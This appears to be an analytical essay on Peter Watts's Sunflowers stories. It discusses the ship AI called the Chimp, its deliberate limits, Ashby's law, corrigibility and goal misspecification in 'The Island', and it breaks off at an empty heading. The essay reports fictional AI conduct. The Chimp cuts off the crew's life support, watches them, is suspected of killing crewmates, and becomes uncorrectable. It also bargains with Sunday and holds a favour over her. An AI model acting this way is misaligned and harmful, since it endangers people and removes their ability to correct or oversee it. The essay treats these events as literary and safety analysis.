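# Peter Watts's Sunflowers stories "The Island", "Hotshot" and "Giants", and the ship AI called the Chimp

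## The mission, the ship and the stories

Sunflowers is a science fiction series by the Canadian writer Peter Watts. It follows the crew of the *Eriophora* (Eri for short), a ship that spends millions of years building wormhole gates across the galaxy under an AI the crew call the Chimp. The mission's designers deliberately made the Chimp less intelligent than the humans aboard. The series consists mainly of three novelettes, "The Island" (2009), "Hotshot" (2014) and "Giants" (2014), and a 2018 novella.

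Watts is a former marine biologist who, according to his CV, wrote his doctoral thesis on the behaviour of harbour seals. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* entry *Watts, Peter* calls *Blindsight* (2006), a novel about first contact with aliens that lack consciousness, perhaps his most impressive single work.

### How the ship builds a gate

A gate is the mouth of a wormhole, a short cut through space that lets travellers step from star to star. Eri's job is to make the first trip to each new site the slow way, without a gate.

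"The Island", which the European Astrobiology Institute reprinted in its anthology *Strangest of All* (2021), follows one build. The site, at the edge of a molecular cloud near a dim red dwarf star, looks good because the cloud is warm and full of raw material. When the story opens, Eri is still half a light-year away, or roughly two and a half years of flight at its speed, but its machines have already started work. The crew call them "vons", after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine could make copies of itself. The vons suck up dust, mine a couple of big asteroids and set up refineries and factories, which make the parts of an enormous ring. All of the material is local, so Eri only has to send the vons ahead and give them time to multiply.

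The finished ring does nothing until the ship flies through it. Eri carries a black hole, which passes through the centre of the ring at about 60,000 kilometres a second, a fifth of the speed of light. The mass of the black hole then opens the wormhole. Watts is vague about how this works, writing that the hole "snags some distant dimension" and drags it into place. Sunday Ahzmundin, the crew member who narrates "The Island", says that drifting a thousand metres off course over a trillion-kilometre approach would kill everyone aboard.

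When the gate ignites, it gives off almost as much gamma and X-ray radiation as a microquasar (a black hole or neutron star that pulls gas off a companion star and fires out jets). The burst turns any living thing close by to ash, shielded or not, which is why it endangers the alien of "The Island". It also destroys the vons and the factories, which have finished their work and are parked beside the ring. Sunday feels sorry for them and would like to take them along, but making new ones at the next site is more efficient than collecting the old ones. By the time the radiation dies down and the wormhole settles, Eri is on its way to the next build.

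The ship never stops at a gate or goes back to one, partly because the crew don't dare to be slow near a gate that is about to ignite and release its burst. The other reason is how Eri moves, which Sunday explains to Dix, a much younger crewmate. Pushing something as heavy as Eri to a fifth of light speed by ordinary means would take the energy output of a whole sun, so people used to assume that any starship would be about the size of a thumb, with a crew of simulated personalities on chips. Then someone found a way to throw a ship's gravitational field out in front of it, so that the ship falls endlessly forward towards its own displaced mass. This method needs mass, which is why Eri is an asteroid, with thick rock wrapped around a black hole.

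The same design makes the ship almost impossible to steer. A turn of a tenth of a degree would do serious damage. At half a degree, the rock might swing onto the new heading, but the black hole would carry straight on and tear out through the ship. Eri can change course only by tiny amounts, and only if it starts months ahead, so it can't turn round and go home for repairs, a new crew or new orders.

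### How the crew live

JJ, who reviewed the 2018 novella for the science fiction news site File 770, puts the crew at 30,000 people, groomed from birth for the job. Almost all are frozen at any time. The Chimp wakes a few for a build, they work for some days, and then they return to the "crypt" for thousands of years while the ship travels to the next site. "The Island" has two people awake for its build and mentions an earlier build with four.

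They also sleep through the dull parts of a build. Early in "The Island", Sunday orders the vons to form a makeshift telescope. The order will take six months to reach them and the first data another four to come back, so she tells Dix to call her in ten months and goes to sleep. Dix is more than ten thousand years old but has been awake for perhaps twenty of those years.

Even with freezing, Sunday reckons that she has two or three hundred years of waking life in total, to spread over as much of the future as she can. *Peter Watts Sunflower Cycle* (Mike Finn's Fiction, 2018) quotes the publisher's description of the novella, which has her awake "one day in a million". JJ places the novella a little more than sixty million years into the voyage, so at that rate she has used up about sixty years by then. "The Island" takes place at least a billion years out, which at the same rate would take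 a thousand years of waking life, several times more than she has. She must have cut her waking time to something like one day in four million.

The crew therefore ration their time awake. Sunday says it takes ten or fifteen builds to fully understand the bargain, and after that people stay up only long enough to manage the build, scheme against the Chimp and get a little human company. She has had time for a hundred postgraduate degrees but never took one, because studying would take up hours she could spend looking at something no human has seen before.

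The arrangement is also lonely, because few people are awake at once and two friends can miss each other for five builds in a row, neither knowing whether the other is asleep or dead. They could find out from the log, but by unspoken custom they don't look, so that each can go on believing the other is fine. In "The Island" Sunday finally looks and finds that two people she cared about died three builds ago.

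Sunday says the radiation on the hull, which the ship's speed intensifies, would kill a person in armour within hours. The crew still go outside occasionally to practise for the day when the Chimp and all its backups fail and humans have to do the maintenance by hand.

### Whom the gates are for

The mission planners, whom the stories call admins, designed the ship and its rules and are long dead. They meant the gates for later generations of humans. JJ describes the launch as a last-ditch effort by people on a poisoned planet, who hoped their descendants would one day have the technology to follow but had no assurance that there would be any descendants.

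The crew's only evidence on this question is what they see come out of the gates they build. After each ignition they watch the new gate until it is too far away for their telescopes to make out. Dix, who has been awake for only a few builds, has seen a ship or two come out, but usually nothing. Sunday has seen much more, including things she calls gods and demons and can't believe were ever human. She wonders whether some are aliens who found the network and now use it, or conquerors who took it over. At other times nothing has come out for build after build, and the crew have inferred that civilisation collapsed somewhere behind them. Then ships appear again, sometimes rather like ones humans might once have built, communicating by radio and laser in voices that sound nearly familiar.

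None of the travellers has ever talked to Eri. The crew tried to make contact so many times that Sunday has lost count, and they gave up long ago. "The Island" opens with Sunday complaining to the travellers, asking whether it is too much for them to say hello now and then, considering who built their roads.

The crew don't know whether they are working for their own remote descendants, for strangers or for whoever wiped those descendants out. Dix says that they are building a human empire. Sunday answers that if the things she has seen were ever human, it was a passing phase, and that the ageing Sun burned Earth black a billion years after they left. The Chimp starts the next build whether or not anybody is using the last one. The mission has no final gate, so it can never be completed, although Sunday says that failure could end it.

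### Publication

"The Island" came first. Telltale Books' *The Island* dates it to July 2009, in *The New Space Opera 2*, an anthology edited by Gardner Dozois and Jonathan Strahan. In 2010 it won the Hugo Award for best novelette, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on. According to Watts's CV, it was also a finalist for the Locus and Theodore Sturgeon awards, and five year's-best anthologies included it. Tachyon Publications included it in Watts's 2013 collection *Beyond the Rift*.

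"Hotshot" appeared in 2014 in *Reach for Infinity*, another of Strahan's anthologies. "Giants" appeared in Chaosium's anthology *Extreme Planets* and then in the September 2014 issue of the online magazine *Clarkesworld*.

Sources disagree on the date of *Extreme Planets*. Watts's CV gives 2014, while JJ and the bibliography site Author Wars, in its entry on *Giants*, give 2013. Author Wars lists a Chaosium ebook before the *Clarkesworld* reprint and the Chaosium paperback after it, so most likely the ebook came out in 2013 and the paperback in 2014. Watts's own date of 2014 is the sensible one to use for the story.

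In the novella, *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* (2018), Sunday and some of her crewmates plot a revolt against the Chimp. They do so even though they are awake for only a few days every few thousand years and the Chimp never sleeps. Watts has also put two fragments online: "Hitchhiker" (2018), which the novella links to, and "Strategic Retreat" (2021).

The newest book with Sunflowers material is *Fold Catastrophes*, which Tachyon Publications published on 22 September 2026. It is Watts's first collection of short fiction since *Beyond the Rift*. Tachyon's description includes the plot of "Giants", in which a gate-building ship tries to survive a passage through a red giant star by hiding inside an ice-giant planet. The other plots in the description don't involve Eri. The collection also contains one previously unpublished work, but Tachyon doesn't give its title or indicate that it belongs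 to the series.

### The order of events

Watts did not write the stories in the order in which they happen. When "The Island" was up for the Hugo he posted a note, which Bookmate reproduces, describing it as a standalone story and also as one episode in a planned series that would begin about a hundred years from now and run to the very end of time. (He also thought of it as a level in a computer game that he would have liked to make.)

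"Hotshot" comes first chronologically, before Eri has left the solar system. *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* follows, more than sixty million years into the voyage. "The Island" and "Giants" come after the revolt, since in both the rebels have already burned out their links, the implants that connected their brains to the Chimp.

The order of "The Island" and "Giants" is less certain. JJ recommends reading "The Island" first, and a reader's review on Goodreads suggests the same, but the best reading order may not be the order of events. *Peter Watts (author)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives a chronology that puts "Giants" before "The Island" and the two fragments last.

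"Giants" probably happens before "The Island", but the evidence for this is figures that the characters mention in passing. The narrator of "Giants" talks as if a few million years had gone by since the rebellion, whereas Sunday in "The Island" can look back on the death of Earth, a billion years after launch. Sunday's figures can't all be exact, since she also says that the Chimp's rules are ten billion years old, that the crew blinded some of its cameras a billion years ago, and that she has wasted "millions" of years on the mission.

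## Why the ship's AI was built to be limited, and how it keeps control

The Chimp got its name because it has roughly as many synapses (the connections between nerve cells, or their machine equivalent) as a chimpanzee. Di Filippo (2018), in *Paul Di Filippo Reviews The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts*, calls it "not particularly bright". Even so, in the European Astrobiology Institute's reprint of "The Island", Sunday admits that it can steer Eri between the stars, calculate million-digit primes almost instantly and improvise a little if the crew stray too far from the mission. But when a star ahead of the ship seems to flicker in a regular pattern, the Chimp measures the pattern exactly and fails to see that something may be asking for help.

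### The argument for a simple mind in charge

The planners' reason for limiting the Chimp emerges in a quarrel between Sunday and Dix, the young crewmate who turns out to be her son. Dix thinks the nickname is an insult, since chimpanzees couldn't talk and the Chimp can. He says the planners gave it a small brain and now the crew complain that it's stupid, which raises the question of why the planners didn't make it smarter.

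Sunday answers that you can never predict the behaviour of a system more complex than you are. If you want a project to stay on track after your death, you don't hand it to something "guaranteed to develop its own agenda". The mission planners knew they would be dead for nearly all of the voyage, so they chose an AI simple enough for them to predict. When Dix says they lobotomised it, Sunday corrects him, saying that they "built it stupid" and took nothing away.

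In a later conversation, she explains the rest of the design and is kinder to the planners. They didn't know how else to keep a mission stable for so long, so they built an AI that couldn't deviate from the plan. They also knew that circumstances would change, so they put humans aboard to deal with whatever the Chimp couldn't. *Russell Letson reviews The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts* (Letson, 2018) also describes the crew as troubleshooters for the AI.

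Sunday's argument doesn't separate predicting what an AI will do from predicting what it will aim for. Someone who always loses to a chess program can't predict its next move, but they can predict that it will try to win. The planners could have accepted an AI whose methods surprised them, as long as it kept building gates. Sunday's argument rules out a smarter AI only if a complex enough mind will sooner or later change its aims, and she gives no argument for that. Her best evidence would be the crew, who mutinied even though the planners had groomed them for the mission.

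Interviewed by McLaughlin (2024) in *First Contact, Consciousness, and Artificial Intelligence*, Watts said he used to think survival instincts were products of evolution, so a machine could become conscious without caring whether it lived or died. He has become less sure because of a theory called free energy minimisation, which holds that consciousness comes from feelings and feelings come from needs. If the theory is right, a conscious AI must have had something like a survival drive before it became conscious, though Watts still doesn't see why needs should have to be felt. He was talking about AI in general, and a survival drive is only one sort of agenda, but his older view makes Sunday's "guaranteed" look too strong. The Chimp fits that older view fairly well, since in "The Island" it defends the mission and never pleads for itself.

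The other half of the argument, that a simple system is predictable, also has a problem. Sunday calls the Chimp cunning as well as stupid, because a million years is long enough to work through every possibility by brute force. The planners may well have known how the Chimp would behave in its first century, but it's much less likely that they foresaw what it would do after a very long feud with its own crew.

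### What Ashby's law adds

Sunday thinks somebody should have told Dix about Ashby's Law. A reader of Watts's blog seems to have taken this for an in-joke about a friend called Madeline, presumably the science fiction writer Madeline Ashby. Watts replied, in the comments under *Islands, Eclipses, and Sundry Other Things*, that the law is real and deals with "control-system complexity". That description is fair, but Sunday misstates the law.

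The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He presents it as a game between a source of disturbances, D, and a regulator, R, played on a table of outcomes. D picks a row, R sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. In a heated water bath, for example, the disturbances include cold draughts, and R is the thermostat, which has to keep the temperature between 36 and 37 degrees. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so R can't get the same outcome every time by always picking the same column.

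Suppose there are ten disturbances and five responses, and R wants the outcome "good". It gets "good" in the first row by using one of its columns. That column can't give "good" again, so the second row needs a different column, and so does the third. After five rows R has used every column, and the sixth row has to end in something else. Ten disturbances and five responses therefore leave at least 10/5 = 2 different outcomes, and at least five of the ten disturbances turn out other than "good". In general, with *r* rows and *c* columns, R can't bring the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. Ashby prefers to measure variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

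variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Only more variety in R's moves can lower that minimum, or as Ashby puts it, "variety can destroy variety".

If the Chimp is the regulator and the galaxy is the source of disturbances, the law is a reason not to build the Chimp stupid, because an AI with few responses will run into situations it can't handle. The law has nothing to do with whether one system can predict another, or whether clever systems develop aims of their own.

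The Chimp needs a crew because each person aboard adds to the stock of responses. Sunday's makeshift telescope is a small example. When she proposes taking the vons off construction and using them as an observatory, the Chimp objects that the build would lose resources. She tells it to factor in the risk from an intelligence powerful enough to control a sun, and it says it doesn't have enough information to do that. She suggests they get some, and the Chimp reassigns the vons at once. It had the machines and could work out where to send them, but it hadn't proposed using them this way.

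The law could still give Sunday some support if the AI were treated as the source of disturbances and the planners as the regulator. Ashby points out that if the regulator always makes the same move, the outcomes will vary as much as the disturbances do. Dead planners are in that position. They wrote their rules before launch, and the rules can cover many contingencies, but only those that somebody thought of. After that the planners can't respond to anything the AI does, so the only way to keep the outcomes narrow is to build an AI that can do only a narrow range of things. This argument is about control rather than prediction, and it is better than Sunday's.

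The planners gave the Chimp the job of holding the course because they had reason to want little variety there. They left surprises to the humans because they had reason to want a lot of variety in whatever dealt with them.

The humans have less to do than the example of ten and five suggests, because that example depends on a strict ban on repeated outcomes, which Ashby himself relaxes. If a response can give the same outcome for up to *k* different disturbances, the minimum falls by a factor of *k*, so with *k* = 2 the five responses might deal with all ten disturbances. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page from the Principia Cybernetica project, gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements. Space between the stars is mostly quiet and the builds are much alike, which is presumably how an AI with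 a chimpanzee's synapse count can run the ship for so long with almost everybody asleep.

### How the Chimp stays in charge

Dix has a good reply to this. He asks why the Chimp is still in control if Sunday is so much smarter and has her own agenda, and suggests that it may be smarter than she thinks.

Sunday believes the Chimp is telling Dix what to say, so she addresses the Chimp directly. "Don't flatter yourself," she says, and tells it that it only follows orders from systems far more complex than itself. She means the planners, who are still in control though they have been dead for the lifetimes of stars.

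That explains where the Chimp's goals come from, but not how a simple machine gets clever people to go along with them. By Ashby's reasoning, the Chimp shouldn't be able to counter everything the crew might do. It doesn't have to, because it runs the ship and can limit what they are able to do.

The Chimp's bluntest means of control is shutting off life support. When Dix asks why the crew don't just quit, Sunday tells him that they tried and the Chimp shut off their life support, and he has no answer. The Chimp later backs up part of her account, reminding her that she has already tried to end the mission and can't. Neither says how long the life support was off or whether anyone died.

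The Chimp also controls the crew less openly, through the waking schedule. It wakes people for each build, so it strongly influences which of them ever meet, and it has all the time between builds to prepare for whatever they plan. Its control of the schedule isn't complete, because Sunday can set her own alarm, and at one point she decides to wake reinforcements without asking. In "The Island", she never accuses the Chimp of deliberately keeping friends apart.

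In an interview with Paul Semel, excerpted in Tachyon Publications' *Incredibly smart and imaginative, Peter Watts' THE FREEZE-FRAME REVOLUTION*, Watts explains that the crew sleep so much because Sunday has to be alive five billion years into the voyage. He started from a reasonable human lifespan and worked back to how often she could wake.

JJ says the AI watches every move the crew make and hears every word. By the time of "The Island", the crew have reduced this surveillance by burning out the Chimp's camera in the crypt, and it can't see into Dix's quarters either. It still knows when somebody wakes, because thawing a body uses power, and it switches the corridor lights on and off as Sunday walks.

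Sunday suspects much more than this. She imagines that while everyone is asleep, the Chimp builds drones to search drawers, X-ray the walls and put every speck of dust back. She has no proof, and the tripwires the crew have left have never shown signs of disturbance. She dismisses this because a patient enough machine could reset them, but that reasoning makes her suspicion impossible to disprove. Whether or not the drones exist, the fear of them helps the Chimp, because the crew leave each other no messages between builds and make plans only face to face, which they seldom get the chance to do.

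The links gave the Chimp more direct access to the crew, letting it send the details of a build straight to a crew member's brain. Dix, whose link still works when Sunday meets him, finds talking slow by comparison. The older crew burned out their links and put up with the inconvenience. Sunday, for example, has to look things up by flicking her eyes over an imaginary keyboard.

When Dix turns up uninvited in Sunday's rooms, she decides that the Chimp is coaching him, partly because she doubts that he knows what "lobotomised" means. Dix insists that he is the one talking. She tells him to come back without his wireless link to the Chimp, and he burns it out, but admits that the Chimp suggested it. For a while he really is on his own, and when he tries to look up "altruism" he finds nothing. Later Sunday finds him lying in his quarters with a cable running into his head. Losing the link has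 made him harder to coach in conversation, but the Chimp can still reach him whenever he plugs in.

The crew also used to have permission to reprogram the parameters in the Chimp's rules. Sunday says this was before things turned ugly, and before they discovered that the planners had anticipated mutiny. She doesn't explain how they lost the permission. The Chimp may have revoked it, or the planners may have arranged for it to lapse. Either way, when the ship meets an alien that the rules make no allowance for, nobody aboard can correct them.

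AI researchers use the word corrigibility for a system's readiness to let authorised people correct, change or stop it. The Chimp had some corrigibility at the start and then lost it, whereas current AI policy tries to make sure that models keep it. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic (January 2026) tells its model Claude to generally put safety first when its aims conflict. This means not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Microsoft's draft code of conduct puts human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). The mission planners instead put the task first and treated the humans on board as a likely source of error. Their concern was reasonable, since an AI that anybody can rewrite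 is only as safe as the person rewriting it, and Anthropic also limits its rule to "appropriate" oversight. But the planners made no provision for their own deaths, so once the crew lost their clearance, nobody was left with the authority to correct the Chimp.

### Dix, a simplified crew member

By the time of "The Island", the open fighting is long over. Parts of the ship are still scorched and uninhabitable, but the two sides have settled into a truce because the Chimp needs humans and the humans need the ship. The existing crew is hostile to the Chimp, however, and Sunday comes to believe that it is raising new humans, starting with Dix.

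Dix is the genetic son of Sunday and Kai, a crewmate with whom she once had an affair, but she didn't know he existed. She knows from the ship's records that the crew manifest has no entry for him until his mid-teens. The mission allowed for new crew, but Sunday expected them to come from perfect genes stored deep in Eri's rock, and Dix has a lopsided face and moves awkwardly.

Dix is also better at calculation than at inference. The living membrane around the star has a thinking patch, the Island, that lies directly in the ship's path. Dix works out in his head that the odds against hitting such a patch by chance are fifty billion to one, but can't see that there must therefore be many of them. When Sunday asks what he would do if someone were signalling to him, he takes a moment to think of signalling back, then quickly lists the laser settings.

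Sunday infers the rest. While Dix lies plugged into the Chimp, she finds that data is flowing into his head too slowly even for detailed pictures, yet his fingers and eyes twitch as if he were in a complete world. She wonders why a machine that could send him rich images would send stick figures, and decides that people simplify things to "manage the unmanageable". Later she tells the Chimp that it has had too much grief from the old crew, so it is starting again with people who don't remember the old days. She adds that it can't raise a human child by itself, any more than wolves could teach one to walk upright, and that it has handed Dix to her in the hope that she will fix him. The Chimp doesn't reply to these claims.

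Sunday is probably right that the Chimp raised Dix. The missing years in the manifest are hard to explain otherwise, and the Chimp is willing to bargain when she threatens to kill him, so it evidently values him. It is harder to say whether the Chimp made him simple on purpose. A mind without much imagination might raise a child like Dix while doing its best, and the Chimp might have thought the thin data feed was a good education. Sunday's comment that it wants her to fix him suggests that the result disappointed it.

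The Chimp had reason to be disappointed in Dix. He has most of its strengths and most of its blind spots, so in Ashby's terms he adds very few responses that it doesn't already have. A crew of people like him would be easier to control but poor at the one job humans are aboard to do.

Sunday's darkest suspicion is about the deaths of Kai and another crewmate, Connie, three builds earlier. According to the log, they were outside on the hull when an airlock jammed. The next one was so far away that they had received a fatal dose of radiation by the time they got inside, and they took hours to die. Ishmael and Dix were the other two awake. When Sunday finds the entry, she hits Dix for not telling her, and he protests that it was in the log all along and nobody hid it.

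At that point she takes the deaths for an accident. She begins to doubt this as she watches Dix with the cable in his head. She thinks that Kai and Connie were tangled and unmanageable too, before "the scenario simplified", and that someone should have warned her about Dix and maybe tried to. She seems to mean that the Chimp killed Kai and Connie to keep them quiet. She hints at this when she tells the Chimp that she won't be as easy to remove as they were, and it neither confesses nor denies it.

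The Chimp had already shown that it would endanger the crew's lives, and Sunday's theory gives it a motive. Her only other evidence is a jammed door, and doors must jam sometimes on a ship that old. The open log entry doesn't prove the Chimp innocent either, because the crew by custom never looked up what had happened to their friends.

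## "The Island": an alien that the AI's rules did not foresee

From half a light-year away, the red dwarf ahead of Eri seems to flicker in a pattern that repeats about every minute and a half. The pulses are identical, but the gaps between them lengthen over each cycle. Dix compares it to a shout, too simple to carry much of a message. The Chimp later says that most repeating signals from living things are just biological rhythms.

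Sunday gets her first clue from a makeshift telescope. The vons are much closer to the star than the ship is, and they see it shining steadily, so something between them and the ship must be dimming the light. When the Chimp widens the view, a ball of thin gas appears around the star, 1.4 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Its edge is too sharp to be natural. A living membrane surrounds the gas and lights up like a soap bubble at the right wavelengths. It is at most two millimetres thick and has pigment cells that can darken or clear, like those in the skin of some animals on Earth.

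Sunday then works out the message. The pulses slow down again and again, which she takes to mean "stop". The crew flash a laser back, and the pattern changes as soon as the light arrives, which would be unlikely if the pulses were only a heartbeat. Dark lines now converge on a point six light-seconds (about 1.8 million km) to one side, and a round shadow slides towards it from the place where Eri will pass through the membrane. Even Dix understands that something wants them to move the gate.

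### How big the mind is

In slow motion, the darkness crosses the membrane in waves at 59,000 km a second. Sunday reasons that a single self can exist only if signals can cross it in about a tenth of a second. If they take longer, the parts drift into being separate selves, as she says happens when someone cuts a brain down the middle. The widest possible mind in the membrane is therefore

59,000 km/s × 0.1 s = 5,900 km

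This is the Island. Sunday assumes that its thoughts travel as fast as its pigment waves, and that a rule about brains holds for every circuit that processes information. She has never met an alien before, so she can't have tested either assumption. If she is right, the whole membrane can't be one mind, because a signal would take over an hour and a half to reach the far side.

Several of the figures in the European Astrobiology Institute's text of the story are wrong. The Chimp and Dix assume that the membrane is a millimetre thick and as dense as water, and both put its mass at 1.4 yottagrams, which the Chimp says is half the mass of Mercury. The membrane's radius is 350 light-seconds, or 105 million km, so its area is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ square kilometres. A millimetre of water weighs a kilogram per square metre, so the membrane's mass should be 1.4 × 10²³ kg, or 140 yottagrams. The stated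 mass is a hundred times too low, but the comparison with Mercury is about right, as the true ratio is 0.42.

Sunday's estimate of the Island's intelligence contains a similar error. The Chimp calculates that a sheet of human brain tissue the size of the Island would have 2 × 10²⁷ synapses. Sunday looks up the equivalent and gets two quadrillion human brains, but at roughly 10¹⁴ synapses per brain, it should be 20 trillion. She then divides by 100,000, because the nearly transparent membrane can't be as dense as a brain, and gets twenty billion. The corrected answer is 200 million brains, which would still make the Island far more intelligent than anyone aboard.

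Dix also gets the odds wrong when he says they are fifty billion to one against hitting the Island by chance. The real odds are about five billion to one. He makes the membrane fifty times too large, and even his own figures would give 250 billion to one.

Sunday's conclusion that there must be many Islands still holds after the correction, but she doesn't take it far enough. Even a million Islands would only improve the odds of a direct hit to one in five thousand, so either the membrane is crowded with them or something else explains the coincidence. She guesses that they are "pretty sparse", though she does tell Dix, months before the gate opens, that the Island probably has neighbours.

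### Why the Chimp won't move the gate

Sunday proposes to shift the whole building site, factories and all, while the vons keep building. The new site is about two million kilometres away by the Chimp's reckoning, and the ship is 182 days out. The site would have to drift at

2 million km ÷ 182 days ≈ 130 metres per second

which is slower than an airliner. Eri will travel about 940 billion km in that time, so it would have to turn by

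2 million km ÷ 940 billion km ≈ 2 microradians (millionths of a radian)

A turn of a tenth of a degree, which would damage the ship, is about 1,700 microradians, more than 800 times as much. Watts also gives the time left as four months, which only raises the figures to about 190 metres per second and three microradians.

The Chimp refuses, saying the change would increase the risk of error beyond the allowable margins "for no payoff". The worry about error is reasonable, because a turn that doesn't harm the hull can still spoil the ship's aim, and even a small miss would be fatal.

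When Sunday points out that an intelligent being is in the way, the Chimp replies that it is already allowing for intelligent alien life. It means the mission planners' conservation rules. Eri must stay clear of planets in "Goldilocks" orbits, where the temperature might suit life, and the Chimp also checks for local signs of spacefaring technology. The site passes both tests because the Island doesn't live on a planet and has no technology.

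The Chimp agrees that the Island's membrane is alive, and itself suggests how the pigment cells work and counts the synapses. *The 2010 Hugo Awards* (2010), a blog review of that year's shortlisted novelettes, is wrong to describe the AI as insisting that the Island is a piece of space junk. The Chimp doubts at first that the flicker is a signal, but its refusal doesn't depend on that doubt. As Sunday realises, it can run its equations a million times and still have "nowhere to put the variable".

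This is a case of goal misspecification, in which a system's goal or rule leaves out something its designers would have cared about. The planners presumably cared about aliens, or they wouldn't have written conservation rules. But they wrote the rules around where they expected aliens to be and what they expected them to build, and the Chimp protects only aliens that fit that description. If the Chimp moves a gate only when the benefit outweighs the added risk, it won't accept even a tiny risk to save the Island, because it counts the benefit of doing so as zero.

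Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily have helped. A smarter AI with the same rules could have estimated the risk better and still had no reason to take the Island into account. It would have needed an instruction to do what the planners meant, and enough understanding of them to work out what that was.

### How Sunday comes to trust the Island

The crew can no longer rewrite the rules, so Sunday appeals to danger to the mission, which the Chimp does care about. She says that a mind that powerful might defend itself, and that its message might be a warning. The Chimp sees no evidence of a threat, but it asks what she needs to find out and tells her to take all the time she needs.

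She looks for a weapon and can't find one. As she searches, she develops a theory that violence is a product of planets. On a planet, resources lie in patches worth fighting over, gravity makes every mistake dangerous, and an occasional asteroid wipes out most of what has evolved. Space is calmer, and a molecular cloud provides food and warmth everywhere. She sees no predators, competitors or parasites around this star, and concludes that the Island can't conceive of an enemy and so must be benign.

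This doesn't follow. Failing to find a weapon suggests that the Island can't attack Eri, but it doesn't show what the Island would do if somebody else could attack for it. The theory also requires the Island's ancestors to have evolved in space. The Chimp has been showing Sunday tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive extreme cold and vacuum, and raising the possibility that something similar outlived its home planet and grew into a colony. She finds this insulting, but if it were true, the Island could have inherited all the habits she blames on planets.

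Dix tells her, correctly, that she can't know the Island wishes them no harm. She replies that any normal person would see it in a second, and that he can't because he is stunted.

In a Goodreads review, Mundy Reimer argues that Sunday's beliefs about the Island contradict each other. If food and light come evenly from all sides, a creature has no need to move and gains nothing from a central self. A single self would have evolved only if it had some advantage over rivals, which implies competition after all. The argument is clever but inconclusive, because a large creature might need a central mind for other reasons, such as repairing holes made by comets. Still, it shows that Sunday has to assume a lot to conclude that the Island's mind is both enormous and innocent.

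Julie Nováková, who edited the European Astrobiology Institute's anthology and wrote the commentary that follows the story, accuses Sunday of anthropomorphising the Island. Sunday insists it is nothing like a human, yet she judges it by assumptions drawn from humans and life on Earth. Nováková, an evolutionary biologist, finds it so hard to imagine how such a creature could evolve that she thinks some civilisation most likely engineered it. Its motives might then be unlike those of anything that evolved naturally, and Sunday's theory about planets would be irrelevant.

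### The bargain over Dix

Sunday still has to move the gate. She waits until Dix goes out on the hull for a maintenance drill with one of the Chimp's remote-controlled machines, then asks the Chimp why she shouldn't lock him out there to die. The Chimp answers that she is his mother and loves him. She says she can't love anyone and will kill him if the gate stays where it is. When the Chimp says it would stop her, she points out that they have a long trip ahead.

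She is careful to ask the Chimp only to delay the mission, not to end it. She tells it that its best plan is no longer available, so it can either save the Island or lose its prototype for a new crew.

The Chimp is silent for some time. Then it says she would owe it, and that otherwise it will tell Dix she threatened to kill him. She says she doesn't care. It warns her that she would lose his trust, and that people need trust out there. When she asks what she would owe, it answers that the debt is a favour, to be repaid in the future. The next scene opens with the gate already moving. Watts never reveals what the favour is.

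Sunday has tied the Island's survival to that of Dix, whom the Chimp values. She hasn't persuaded it to value the Island itself. The Chimp now accepts a change that it had said was beyond the allowable margins, so the margins can't have been as fixed as they sounded, and the Chimp could apparently exceed them for something it wanted.

The bargain gets around a bad rule, but anyone ruthless enough to threaten Dix could have moved the gate, whether or not moving it was a good idea. Besides Dix's safety, the Chimp also got a favour owed by Sunday. She nearly laughs at the idea of owing a machine a favour, but the Chimp expects to be running the ship for millions of years and can wait a long time for her to return it.

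Sunday is confident during the negotiation because the Chimp is "a simpler system trying to figure out a smarter one". But she is the simpler system when she deals with the Island. She told Dix that nobody can predict a system more complex than themselves, yet she trusts a mind that she estimates is equivalent to billions of human brains.

### The second signal

Less than three minutes before the gate opens, the star flickers again. Sunday hopes for a moment that the Island is thanking them. But this flicker comes from straight ahead, and it is disorderly, as if something had cried out in surprise. Dix thinks they didn't move the gate far enough. Sunday says they moved it exactly as far as the Island told them to. She reads the new signal as "stop", as she did the first, but the ship can't stop. It flies through the gate, which ignites, and the burst kills whatever was signalling.

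Sunday checks the numbers every hour afterwards and finds no mistake. She concludes that the Island used the ship as a flyswatter. She doesn't know why, but suggests a war, a wish for more territory or a family quarrel. Dix offers the more innocent explanation that the Island thought the place was empty.

His suggestion is hard to believe at first. The Island noticed a ship half a light-year away and picked out one particular spot, so it ought to have known what was living six light-seconds from itself. But the second being apparently failed to notice a large construction site that had been drifting towards it for months, so the Island might have missed its neighbour too.

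The Island may also have known about its neighbour without wanting to kill it. Watts doesn't say how far the burst reaches, but Sunday assumes that moving the gate 1.8 million km will spare the Island. If the burst kills out to half that distance, about 54,000 evenly spread Islands would be enough to put one, on average, within range of any gate in the membrane, although together they would cover only a hundred-thousandth of it. The Island might have had nowhere harmless to send the gate, and saved itself knowing that another would die. Sunday's reading is still the most likely, because the second being was directly ahead at the spot the Island chose, but the evidence doesn't prove malice.

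The Chimp's plan would have killed the first Island and spared the second, and Sunday's did the opposite. The Chimp had said that moving the gate would bring no payoff, which was correct if one counts only the minds lost. It was right by luck, because it did not know the second Island existed and would have disregarded that being under its rules anyway.

Sunday had less excuse. She had worked out that there were probably other Islands, but she still thought of the new site as a "vacant lot". Nováková suggests that she could have sent the vons to explore the site, or sent it a signal to make sure that nobody would be harmed. Nováková worries that exploring would have taken precious time, but Sunday had enough. With 182 days to go, the ship was about 36 light-days from the site, so sending the vons an order and getting their first report would have taken about two months. Sunday could have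 started moving the gate in the meantime and still had four months to adjust its course. She had already used the vons as a telescope once.

### What reviewers made of it

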